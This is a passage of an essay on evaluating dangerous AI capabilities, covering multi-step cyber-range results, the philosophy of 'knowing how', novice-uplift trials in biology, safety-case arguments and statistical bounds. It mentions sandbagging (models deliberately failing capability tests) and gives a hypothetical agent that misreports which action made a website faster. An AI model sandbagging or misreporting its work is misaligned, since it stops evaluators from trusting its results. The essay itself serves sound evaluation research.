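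To find out what the model knows about D, evaluators could start by asking it for the missing step, since it may have left the step out for brevity. They could also ask people with the skills the threat model assumes whether they notice the gap and how, on paper, they would fill it. And they should compare the 25 answers. If different answers leave out different steps, two of them together may contain the whole of D, so a user who asked twice could have the complete method even though the graders were right that every answer was incomplete.

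### Why scores on the parts do not add up

Evaluators often test the parts of a task separately, but good scores on the parts don't by themselves show that the model knows the whole. In Wang's logic, an agent who knows how to get from p to r and from r to q also knows how to get from p to q. This rule applies only if the first step ends in the state where the second begins. A question about one part usually doesn't test this, because the examiner supplies the starting point.

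Someone can also know how to do two things separately without knowing how to do them at the same time. Fervari and colleagues point out that a person can know how to drive and how to get drunk, but not how to do both at once. Similarly, a cook with one burner may know how to make the sauce and how to boil the pasta, but not how to serve both hot.

Even when the steps fit together, small failure rates accumulate. If a model succeeds at each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. If it can notice a failure and retry each step once, with the same chance of success, the probability rises to (1 − (1 − p)²)ⁿ. The results for 32 steps, the length of the test described below, are as follows.

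| Success at each step | All 32 steps, no retries | All 32 steps, one retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |

A model that scores 95 per cent on every component would thus complete the whole task less than one time in five without retries, and more than nine times in ten with them. The evaluators' rules affect how much a model can recover from its mistakes. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that letting models submit answers repeatedly broadly improved their performance, and that telling them whether an answer was correct helped most where it could guide further search.

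Even without retries, success at one step may not be independent of success at the others. Suppose the model still succeeds at each step in 95 per cent of attempts, but the failures at every step occur in the same attempts, perhaps because misinterpreting the task at the start makes every step fail. It then completes the whole task 95 per cent of the time. If the failures are instead spread out so that every attempt contains at least one, it never completes the task. Component scores of 95 per cent are therefore compatible with any overall success rate from 0 to 95 per cent.

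Failing a single step can also block the whole task. A model that always succeeds at 31 of 32 steps but always fails the other averages about 97 per cent on the steps and scores 0 on the whole task. An evaluator who looked only at the average would think the model was nearly perfect.

A model given the information it lacks for an attack may still fail to carry it out. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a benchmark of 1,148 simulated networks on which models must carry out multi-stage attacks. When the researchers supplied the targets, their known flaws and the necessary credentials, all four models they compared did substantially better, but the best still failed on nearly half of the networks.

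### A test with 32 steps

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure how well models connect such pieces. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Evaluators can measure how far each attempt gets as well as whether it succeeds.

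According to *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Both averages come from attempts with a budget of 10 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The best single attempt by any of the seven models in the study completed 22 steps.

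In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that, with a budget of 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in three of its ten attempts, the first full completions by any model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten.

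The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI later tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps and finished all of them in one of ten attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best completion rates were six and seven out of ten.

These figures allow a rough check on the independence assumption. If that assumption held, every step had the same chance p of success, and each attempt ended at its first failure, the average number of steps completed would be p + p² + … + p³². One can solve for the p that gives the average AISI observed and use it to predict how many attempts should have finished.

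| Model | Average steps | Implied success per step | Predicted completions in 10 | Actual completions in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 2.5 | 1 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 97.6% | 4.6 | 3 |

The calculation predicts about nine completions in 30 attempts, and there were four. Ten attempts per model is too few to conclude much from any one row, but all three models finished less often than predicted. One likely reason is that the steps are not equally hard. A difficult step late in the chain would stop attempts that had already got far, leaving the average high and the number of completions low.

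Another possible reason is the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a model may fail only because it ran out of tokens, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. The sixteen-step result therefore applies to Opus 4.6 with a particular budget, and a user with a larger one might get further.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) presented results from a harder test, a simulated network with stronger security. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

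Zero Energy also tests a different kind of knowledge. AISI had built a route into The Last Ones, so the model had to find and follow a route that was certain to exist. AISI planted no route in Zero Energy, and the two Astra models found ones that its designers had not intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists limits to this result: the models ran without their safeguards, no human defenders responded to them, and a configuration error gave them a better starting position than AISI intended.

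### What half the steps could mean

Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 both completed about half of The Last Ones on average, but only Kimi K3 demonstrated a complete method, because it finished the whole chain once and Opus 4.6 never did. Models with the same average can differ much more than this. A model that stops at step 16 in every attempt averages 16 steps, and so does a model that finishes half of its attempts and fails at the first step in the rest. The difference matters to someone worried about attacks because only the second model ever completes the chain.

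Partial credit causes a similar problem in other tests. ExploitBench, for example, gives models credit for getting part of the way to a working attack on a piece of software. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on this benchmark, but CAISI found that it reached the most serious outcome on the scale in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average. A reader who saw only the score could easily think that Kimi K3 had succeeded about a third of the time.

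By Pavese's standard, Opus 4.6 "knows in part" how to take over the network, but so does GPT-4o, which averaged fewer than two steps. It would be more informative to use Wang's starting and finishing conditions and say that, given access to the network, Opus 4.6 can typically get to about step 16. That doesn't show what it knows about the remaining steps, because an attempt that ends at step 16 doesn't test them.

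AISI ran into this problem with Cooling Tower, its simulation of an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI cautioned that the model was not necessarily weak at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in a different part of the simulation, an ordinary computer network. In May, the newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

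Step counts also don't show why a model failed. GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until about step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that this kind of result cannot show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long plan.

Evaluators could test how much of a method a model is missing by starting some attempts partway through, with the earlier steps already done. If a model that usually stalls at step 11 can finish when it starts from step 12, it probably has one gap, and a user who can get past that step could obtain the whole method. If it stalls again a few steps later wherever it starts, it has trouble with many steps or with keeping a plan going, and the user would have to do much more of the work.

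## Knowing how, being able, and enabling someone else

Even when a model's answer is complete, someone still has to carry out the steps. So "the model knows how to bake bread" can mean that the model can state a method, that it can carry one out, or that a person can carry one out with the model's help.

A model can know how to do something, be able to do it, or enable someone else to do it, without the other two being true. A model that only produces text can state a correct bread recipe, but it can't bake, and its user may still burn the bread. A model that controls a kitchen robot might bake good bread but describe its method badly. A model that never states a whole method may still enable someone to bake bread if she already has a recipe and only needs to find out why her dough won't rise.

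OpenAI's virology questions test what a model can state, AISI's simulated networks test what it can carry out, and human trials test what people can do with it. If all three results are described as the model "knowing how", a reader may wrongly apply a result about one to another.

### Knowing how without being able

Philosophers have long disputed whether a person can know how to do something she cannot do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many readers take Ryle to have held that knowing how to do something is the same as having an ability, or a set of dispositions to act skilfully. Ryle argued that hearing a set of truths, whatever they were, would not instantly make a stupid player clever.

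The Encyclopedia gives a similar example about swimming. Suppose you can't swim, and an instructor points at a swimmer and correctly tells you that you could swim that way too. You now know a fact that answers the question of how you could swim, but you still don't know how to swim. This is a problem for the theory that knowing how to do something means knowing an answer to that kind of question. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who defended such a theory in 2001, replied that you must know the answer in a distinctively practical way, an idea critics find obscure. For a model that only states methods, evaluators can avoid the problem by requiring enough detail for someone to follow, which would rule out an answer like "Do what she is doing."

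Stanley and Williamson also offered two cases against Ryle. A master pianist who loses her arms in an accident still seems to know how to play the piano, although she no longer can. A ski instructor may know how to perform stunts that he has never managed himself. Barker's *Knowing How and Being Able* (2024) cites a survey of 190 people, 81 per cent of whom judged that the instructor knows how to do the stunts but is unable to do them.

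Barker herself disagrees with the majority. She thinks the instructor knows how one does the stunts, which is different from knowing how to do them himself. She compares him to an unathletic scientist who has studied the mechanics of the stunts. The scientist also has knowledge that could guide a skier, but it seems odd to say that he knows how to do the stunts. She suggests that the instructor may seem different because we imagine he would come closer to succeeding if he tried, or because he is good at teaching. But teaching is a separate skill. Ryle thought that giving good advice takes the "ability to abstract, ability to express and ability to impress", none of which a person needs to act well herself.

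A model could likewise contain every fact about a method and still explain it in terms that only a specialist can follow. It would then be more like the scientist than the instructor, and a test with expert graders might not reveal the difference.

A person can also be able to do something without knowing how to do it. In a case from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but whenever Susie smokes she unconsciously taps the cigarette pack, which he can't stand. Susie annoys Joe every time she tries, but she doesn't know how to annoy him.

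An AI agent could be in Susie's position. Suppose that, when asked to make a website faster, it always compresses the images and then restarts the server. Only the restart makes the site faster, but the agent reports that the compression did. An evaluator who measured only the site's speed would correctly record a success each time. A user who followed the report on her own server, and skipped the restart, would find her site no faster. Success at a task is thus weak evidence that a model can tell someone else how to do it.

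### Two readings of "knows how"

Boylan (2024), in *Knowing How Is Knowing How You Are (or Could Have Been) Able*, argues that both sides are right about some uses of the phrase. In his example, Rachmaninov has permanently damaged a little finger but remembers perfectly how he used to play his Third Piano Concerto. It seems true that he knows how to play it. But suppose he has to choose a program for a tour next month and hasn't worked out how to play the hard passages with four fingers on that hand. Now it sounds right to say he knows how to play his Preludes but not the concerto. If he could play it again after months of practice, we might say he had relearned how to play it, which would be strange unless he had in some sense stopped knowing how.

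Boylan explains this with a hidden "can" in phrases such as "how to" and "where to". Roughly, a person knows how to do A if, for some action B, she knows she can do A by doing B. We can interpret this "can" with all the facts held fixed or with some set aside. In his example, a stranger asks you at midnight where to buy a newspaper, when every shop you know of is shut. You could truthfully answer either that you don't know where to buy one, or that you do know but the shops are shut.

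He calls the reading that holds all the facts fixed "indicative" and the one that sets some aside "subjunctive". On the indicative reading, Rachmaninov doesn't know how to play the concerto, because he can't play it with his injured hand. On the subjunctive reading he does, because he knows a way he could play it if his hand were uninjured. Only the indicative reading entails that someone who knows how to play is able to play. The subjunctive reading still requires that they could have been able to, given what they know, so a person who has only watched a pianist doesn't know how to play on either reading.

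Language models with and without tools differ in much the same way.

| Model | Indicative: it knows a way it can do the task as things are | Subjunctive: it knows a way it could do the task if some facts were different |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with tools that can reliably take over a test network | True | True |
| The same agent after the developer removes its tools | False | True |
| A text-only model with a complete bread recipe | False | Unclear, because it has never had a body |

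An agent that has lost its tools may still be useful to someone who has them. Boylan describes a gymnast who invents a routine while taking a performance-enhancing drug and can no longer perform it once she stops. Another gymnast on the drug would still want her as a teacher. Likewise, removing a model's tools limits what it can carry out, but not necessarily what it can tell someone else.

The bread recipe is harder to classify. We can imagine Rachmaninov playing just by imagining him uninjured, but to imagine a language model kneading dough, we have to give it a body, and the recipe might not suit that body. Boylan describes a similar case, in which Billie teaches skiing well but has such an unusual physique that she would fall if she followed her own instructions. He thinks she knows how one skis but not how to ski. Similarly, it seems most accurate to say that the text-only model knows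 how a person bakes bread.

A philosopher who shares Barker's view would say that being able to state a method for doing T isn't know-how in the sense under dispute. This matters little to an evaluator, because the person who follows the instructions can carry out the physical steps. But the evaluator should report that the model can state a method, because it would be false to say that the model is able to do T.

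### When a model has a capability

For tasks that a model can do itself, including stating a method, we still need to decide how much success is enough. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from the traditional idea that a person can do something when she would succeed if she tried. They adapt it so that it doesn't depend on whether a model is an agent or has intentions.

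They first argue that succeeding by luck doesn't count as having a capability. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each word fragment at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct answer to any question, but it would be silly to say it can answer questions. A capability therefore requires reliable success over a range of suitable questions.

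Failure also doesn't always show that a capability is missing. Kevin, Harding and Sharadin's expert on Ming vases, may misjudge a vase in bad light and still be an expert. A model's success can similarly depend on how a request is worded and how the software selects the model's output, so Harding and Sharadin ask whether there is any set of conditions under which the model would succeed reliably.

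Even reliable success can happen for the wrong reason. Kevin might have memorized which vases in the test were forgeries, or he might be sorting them by how worn they look. A model that answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" may have added the numbers, but if the user has just told it to answer 57 to everything, the answer is no evidence that it can add.

Their definition combines these points. A model is able to do a task if there are conditions under which its outputs that are best explained as directed at the task succeed reliably across questions. They call such an output "trying", but the definition doesn't depend on that word.

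To find out whether a model is trying, they suggest changing the input in two ways. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "23 + 34" becomes "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that was only obeying the instruction to answer 57 would still answer 57 when the numbers changed. The evaluator then discards the outputs in which the model wasn't trying and calculates the success rate on the rest.

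On this account, a refusal is not an attempt. Counting refusals as correct answers, as OpenAI did on its 60 questions, would therefore distort the success rate, and so would counting them as incorrect. SecureBio left refusals out, which fits the account better if enough answers remain. Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions about a capability when the model tries only a narrow range of questions.

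The definition also helps with models that developers have trained to refuse. Harding and Sharadin think that such training mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful, and has little effect on how often it succeeds when it tries. A filter that blocks the output has a similar effect. With a perfect filter, the system the public uses would lack the capability, but the underlying model would still have it.

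Harding and Sharadin concede several difficulties:

- Two capabilities might produce the same behavior in every test, and no change to the input could then tell them apart.
- For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is a relevant one, so the evaluator can't check whether the answer stays the same under irrelevant changes.
- Behavior never fully settles which explanation is best. Researchers may have to examine the model's internal workings as well.
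- Training might one day work so well that no prompt could make a model try. It could then be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet we would probably say that the training had removed the ability. They mention an amendment that looks only at actions the model is reasonably likely to perform.

Task T has several correct answers, so a harmless change in the prompt's wording might move the model from method B to method D even though it is still trying to do the same thing. Evaluators would have to check that its answers are still attempts at T, not that they stay the same.

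Harding and Sharadin are right that a model which has memorized the answers to an arithmetic test may be unable to add. But a user who wants one working method for T doesn't care whether the model worked it out or repeated it from its training data. Their account allows for this, since Kevin could do his job well at an auction house that sold only vases he had memorized. A model that has memorized method B can state it, but we need other evidence to claim that it could devise a new method or fix B when something goes wrong.

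### Does the model know method A?

The model gave method A in full once in 200 attempts. The earlier assumption that a single complete answer counts as knowing a method was convenient but too generous, and it put A on the list with B.

Boylan gives the example of Carol, who hits a dartboard half the time and misses it completely the rest. It seems too kind to say that she knows how to hit the board and too harsh to say that she doesn't, and Boylan argues that neither claim is clearly true. He explains that no action available to Carol settles that she will hit the board, so there is no clear answer for her to know about how to hit it. But "she can't hit the board, but she might" also sounds contradictory.

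A model that gives A only 0.5 per cent of the time may still know how, even though Carol, with a success rate of 50 per cent, doesn't clearly know how. The model's 0.5 per cent isn't a success rate, because nobody asked it for A. Suppose we asked a cook on 200 evenings what she would make for dinner, and she said spaghetti 170 times and risotto once. Her answers would show what she prefers, but very little about how well she makes risotto.

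In Harding and Sharadin's terms, we don't know how often the model was trying to give A. It may have tried once and succeeded, in which case it might give A every time someone asked for it. It may instead have mixed up pieces of B and D and arrived at A by accident. To find out, evaluators would have to ask for A by name many times, with varied wording. The results might look like one of these:

- If the model gave A completely in 95 of 100 attempts, it would be fair to say that it knows A.
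- If it did so in 50, it would be in Carol's position, and the evaluators should report the rate instead of choosing between "knows" and "does not know".
- If it did so in one, "knows A" would be misleading, but so would "cannot give A", since it sometimes does.

Harding and Sharadin add that how reliably a model must succeed depends on the capability. For harmful capabilities, success in a single situation may be enough to cause concern.

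How much a rare success matters also depends on the user. One success is slim evidence that the rate is 0.5 per cent, as the next section explains, but if it is, someone who asked 200 times would have about a 63 per cent chance of seeing A at least once. She would also need to tell A apart from the four accounts of something that doesn't work, which would be easier for an expert than for a novice.

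### If models know nothing

Some people would object to this discussion because they think language models don't know anything. Harding and Sharadin note a long-running argument about whether these models are "stochastic parrots" that only reproduce statistical patterns in text.

Others grant language models a limited kind of knowledge. Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, in *From Task Structures to World Models* (2024), credit them with "instrumental knowledge", which the models gain by using next-word generation as an instrument. They contrast this with the "worldly knowledge" that people have, and ask how far a model can recover it. Céline Budding, in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), argues that the models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense. Roughly, a system has such knowledge if a single internal state is the common cause of a family of related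 outputs.

Most of what evaluators need to report doesn't depend on who is right, because each kind of capability claim can be stated without the word "knows". For example, people can learn to cook from a cookbook even though the book itself knows nothing.

| Kind of claim | Version without "knows" | Most direct evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model can state a method | Asked how to do T, it gives a complete working method in most attempts | Specialists grade its answers |
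| The model can carry out a method | Given certain tools, it completes T in most attempts | Evaluators run it with those tools and check the result |
| A person with the model can carry out a method | People who have the model complete T, and do so more often than people who don't | A trial compares the two groups |

We can also still distinguish the one-method reading from the all-methods reading by asking whether a model states some working method or every one. But we lose a reason to expect more of the model than we have seen. If a person knows method B, we expect her to notice an error in someone else's version of it and to answer questions about it that are worded in unfamiliar ways. Someone who denies that models know anything can't assume a model that recites B has these abilities, and has to test each one separately. If Budding is right and the same internal state produces all of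 the model's answers about B, success on some of these tests is a better reason to expect success on the others.

Evaluators also have to stop talking about a model's false beliefs. They can instead report the rate at which the model presents bogus methods as working ones, which is four in 200 for task T.

### What people achieve with a model

Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to produce malware with a model that can't produce it on its own. A model might also be able to do something alone that people can't do with its help. The laboratory trial with 153 participants that CSIS cites, the largest of its kind, may contain examples of this.

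*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. After everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models, the researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests.

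The participants then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence, and the researchers told them the goals but not the methods. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference far from statistically significant. The group with models had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. The biggest gap was on one of the core tasks, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed significance.

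Because so few people finished, the researchers afterwards pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a moderate reduction, no change or more than a doubling, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 85 per cent. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the group with AI models than in the group without.

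This trial can't rule out that the models gave uplift. The researchers planned it expecting about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the other group to complete the core sequence. The actual rates were much lower, and at those rates they calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also caution against treating a result from mid-2025 models as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving. As of October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models, so their effect on novices in a laboratory is unknown.

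The results are different for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues compared novices who had models with novices who had only the internet. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people who could program did coding tasks and tasks for agents. Those with models did much better than those without, and on some tests they beat experts. The models often did better still when they worked alone, so the novices were not making full use of the models' capabilities.

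### How a correct method can fail to help

A model may output a complete and correct method without measurably helping anyone. One possible reason is that people could find the method without the model, for example in a textbook.

Another is that finding out what to do may not be the hard part of the task. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory skills better from a demonstration than from text. Similarly, more facts wouldn't have kept the swimming instructor's student afloat.

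People may also fail to get the method out of the model, or to recognize it when they do. Forty per cent of the participants with models never uploaded an image for the model to analyze. But those who used the models more did not do significantly better on the task the researchers checked, so greater use alone may not be enough. On another task, the models often gave wrong details. Participants with models asked for materials sooner than those without, but asked for the correct ones about as often.

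This helps explain how a model can score well on tests while people using it get weak results in a laboratory. In an essay published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers recalls that OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The trial's participants could use o3. But experts wrote those questions, and a novice may not know enough to ask them.

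A real gain in information can go unnoticed. Suppose that a person succeeds only if she finds a working method and then carries it out, and that a model raises her chance of finding one from 60 to 90 per cent but changes nothing else.

| Person | Finds a working method | Carries it out once found | Succeeds | Expected successes among 76 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without the model | 60% | 7% | 4.2% | 3 |
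| Novice with the model | 90% | 7% | 6.3% | 5 |
| Trained person without the model | 60% | 80% | 48% | 36 |
| Trained person with the model | 90% | 80% | 72% | 55 |

The same help from the model adds about two successes among 76 novices, which a trial could easily miss, but about 18 among 76 trained people. A null result for novices therefore doesn't rule out that the model's information would be valuable to someone who already has the practical skill. Trained people may gain more than the example suggests, because they can also ask better questions and catch the model's mistakes.

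Experts may also gain less. If 95 per cent of them could find a method without the model, the model would add little. Whether they gain more or less depends on the method and on how much the people in the threat model already know. This can't be determined from a trial with novices, and no published trial seems to have measured how much a model helps experts in a physical laboratory.

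## What successes and failures in testing prove

If a model writes out a complete method for task T and specialists confirm that it works, then the model knows how to do T on the one-method reading, no matter how many other attempts fail. A single failure cannot show that the model doesn't know how to do T, because the evaluators may have worded the request badly, tested the wrong method or stopped too early.

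This asymmetry comes from the logical form of the claims. In the table, S(m, e) means that the model gives method m in full when evaluators use elicitation e.

| Claim | In symbols | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Knows how to do T (one-method) | ∃m ∃e S(m, e) | Success with one method |
| Does not know how to do T | ∀m ∀e ¬S(m, e) | Failure with every method under every reasonable elicitation |
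| Knows every method | ∀m ∃e S(m, e) | Success with each method |
| Does not know every method | ∃m ∀e ¬S(m, e) | Failure with one method under every reasonable elicitation |

Both negative claims contain "for every e", so even the modest claim that a model doesn't know method C requires evaluators to rule out every reasonable way of getting C out of it. Which ways are reasonable depends on the threat model, because a government can try things a hobbyist can't.

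Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a model's successes set a lower bound on what it can do, but that failures on current tests, however many, don't set an upper bound.

### When a success misleads

A success can still be weaker evidence than it looks, for example when the answer was leaked to the model. How much this matters depends on where the leak happened. If the answer was in the training data, users can still get it from the model. But if the evaluators accidentally left a copy in a folder the model could open during the test, users without that folder may not get the answer.

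A model may also succeed partly because the test setup made the task easier. A cook may produce a perfect dinner because the examiner laid out the ingredients in the order she needed them. The configuration error in AISI's Zero Energy test similarly helped the models by starting them in a better position than AISI intended.

Graders' mistakes matter most when successes are rare. In 29 of the 200 attempts at task T, the model gave either an incomplete method D or something that doesn't work. Suppose the one answer that the specialists accepted as method A was really a thirtieth failure. If they wrongly pass one failed answer in 30, we would expect one such mistake here. That single error could explain all the evidence that the model can state A, but not the 170 correct accounts of B.

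Evaluators can check for these problems by rereading the transcript, asking another specialist to grade the answer, and repeating the test without the suspected help. Doubts about a claim that a model can't do something are harder to check because they concern methods and prompts nobody tried.

### The inability argument

Some developers and researchers set out claims about safety as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote a template for arguing that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk, even without safeguards. Applied to task T, an argument of this type runs as follows:

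1. The threat model lists every relevant method.
2. The tests cover every method on the list.
3. The evaluators elicited at least as much from the model as the people in the threat model could.
4. The scores fell below the threshold for concern.
5. So the model lacks the capability, as far as those people are concerned.

The template begins with the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It then divides attacks into conventional and novel ones. For conventional attacks, developers list combinations of attacker, type of attack and target, such as a non-expert looking for flaws in critical infrastructure. They then choose proxy tasks, exercises that stand in for the real activity, and test whether the model could raise the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues call the ways a step could fail "defeaters".

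The list of methods is the hardest part to defend, because nobody can show that it is complete. Some methods may be secret, so Goemans and colleagues suggest working with governments. For novel attacks, their template relies on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline quickly. They acknowledge that harm could happen faster than a developer responds, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. Withdrawing a model whose weights are public does not help once people have copied it.

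A better defense of an incomplete list is that it includes the easiest attacks. If the model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones that nobody listed. This assumes that models find the same things easy as people do, and Barnett and Thiergart warn that models' abilities may be very different from ours. Specialists might consider method B the easiest way to do task T, while the training data contained a clear account of method E and only scattered remarks about B. The model could then fail at B and still explain E in full.

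A complete list of methods would still not help if the tests didn't cover it. The specialists know five methods for T, but the evaluators never asked for any of them by name. The evaluators could argue that failure on the methods they tested predicts failure on the rest. That inference is reasonable if all five methods depend on one difficult step that the model can't explain, but weak if each method has its own difficulty.

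Proxy tasks raise a similar problem, because evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly on, and scoring each task separately may miss what the model can do by combining skills. Goemans and colleagues recommend having outsiders check the choice of tasks and running experiments to measure how well people of different skill levels do on them. But they still assume in their template that nothing else about the proxies can go wrong if the tasks and score thresholds are adequate.

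The third premise, on elicitation, has failed in practice. Barnett and Thiergart cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of software flaws of a common type. When other researchers ran the same model with better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent with one attempt at each flaw and all of them with several. A claim that the model was unable to exploit these flaws, based on the original score, would have been badly wrong.

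Barnett and Thiergart also give the best reply. When the worry is misuse by people, evaluators only need to be better than the likely attackers at getting dangerous capabilities out of the model, not to find everything it could ever do. They often have advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and the ability to train the model further. But these advantages last only while the weights are secure, and Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that evaluators could probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not governments. It is therefore easier to support the claim that novices can't get a dangerous capability out of a model than the same claim about states. Such claims should also be dated, because attackers can use newer tools on the same model later.

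A model might also fail a test deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered this very unlikely for the models of the time. By 2026 Anthropic was checking for it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi reports that the company had a model look for sandbagging or refusals in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. This check works only if deliberate failure leaves some trace in the text. According to the same commentary, Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its visible reasoning.

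Evaluators can read the scores directly, but an average over methods can hide one that the model knows completely. Suppose evaluators asked for each of T's five methods by name, and the model always gave B and never gave the others. Its average would be 20 per cent, well below a threshold of 50 per cent, even though it knew how to do T. A claim of inability therefore requires a low score on every method.

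### How doubts add up

Small doubts about each premise can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) calculated this for a seven-component fragment of the cyber template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole fragment, they needed to be 99.3 per cent confident in each component. They doubted that anyone could reach that level for judgments about uncertain matters such as future events.

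If we are 95 per cent confident in each of the four premises about task T, and our doubts are independent, we can be about 81 per cent confident (0.95⁴) that all four are true. The figure is 95 per cent if the doubts overlap as much as possible and 80 per cent if they don't overlap at all. These figures measure how well the argument supports its conclusion. The model could still lack the capability if a premise were false, for example if evaluators forgot to test a method that the model doesn't know.

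Barrett and colleagues point out that an argument might be stronger if several lines of evidence supported the same claim. For T, evaluators could combine failed tests with evidence that the training data contained nothing about a method. The evidence about training data helps only if it doesn't depend on the same assumptions as the tests.

### What no appearance in 200 attempts shows

The model never gave method C in 200 attempts at task T. If each attempt independently has probability p of producing C, the probability of seeing no C in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 200, this falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1.5 per cent. The evaluators can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that C appears in less than about 1.5 per cent of attempts. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. Here, 95 per cent confidence means that if the true rate were 1.5 per cent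 or more, a set of 200 attempts would produce no C at most one time in 20.

That is a weak bound when a model has many users.

| True rate of C per attempt | Chance that 200 attempts miss C | Chance of C at least once in 1,000 attempts | Chance of C at least once in 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
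| 0.01% | 98% | 10% | 63% |

If C appeared in 0.1 per cent of attempts, the evaluators would probably not see it, but somebody who tried 1,000 times probably would. To lower the upper bound on that rate to 0.1 per cent, the evaluators would need about 3,000 attempts in which C never appeared.

Method A appeared once in 200 attempts, so its true rate is very uncertain. The observed rate is 0.5 per cent, but a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 per cent. The chance of seeing A in another 200 attempts could therefore be anywhere from 3 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

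More importantly, these figures apply only to the evaluators' request, which named no method. The bound of 1.5 per cent is on how often the model brings up C unprompted, and the model may still be able to state C when asked about it directly.

Varying the wording of a request makes the test more informative. Suppose a question can be worded in 100 ways, and one wording produces C half the time while the others never do. The evaluators don't know which wording works, and they can make only 200 attempts. The last column shows what would happen if every wording instead produced C 0.5 per cent of the time.

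| How evaluators spend 200 attempts | Chance of missing C: one wording works half the time | Chance of missing C: every wording works 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, 200 times | 99% | 37% |
| Ten wordings, 20 times each | 90% | 37% |
| All 100 wordings, twice each | 25% | 37% |

On average the two cases have the same rate, so a report that says only "0 of 200" leaves out something important.

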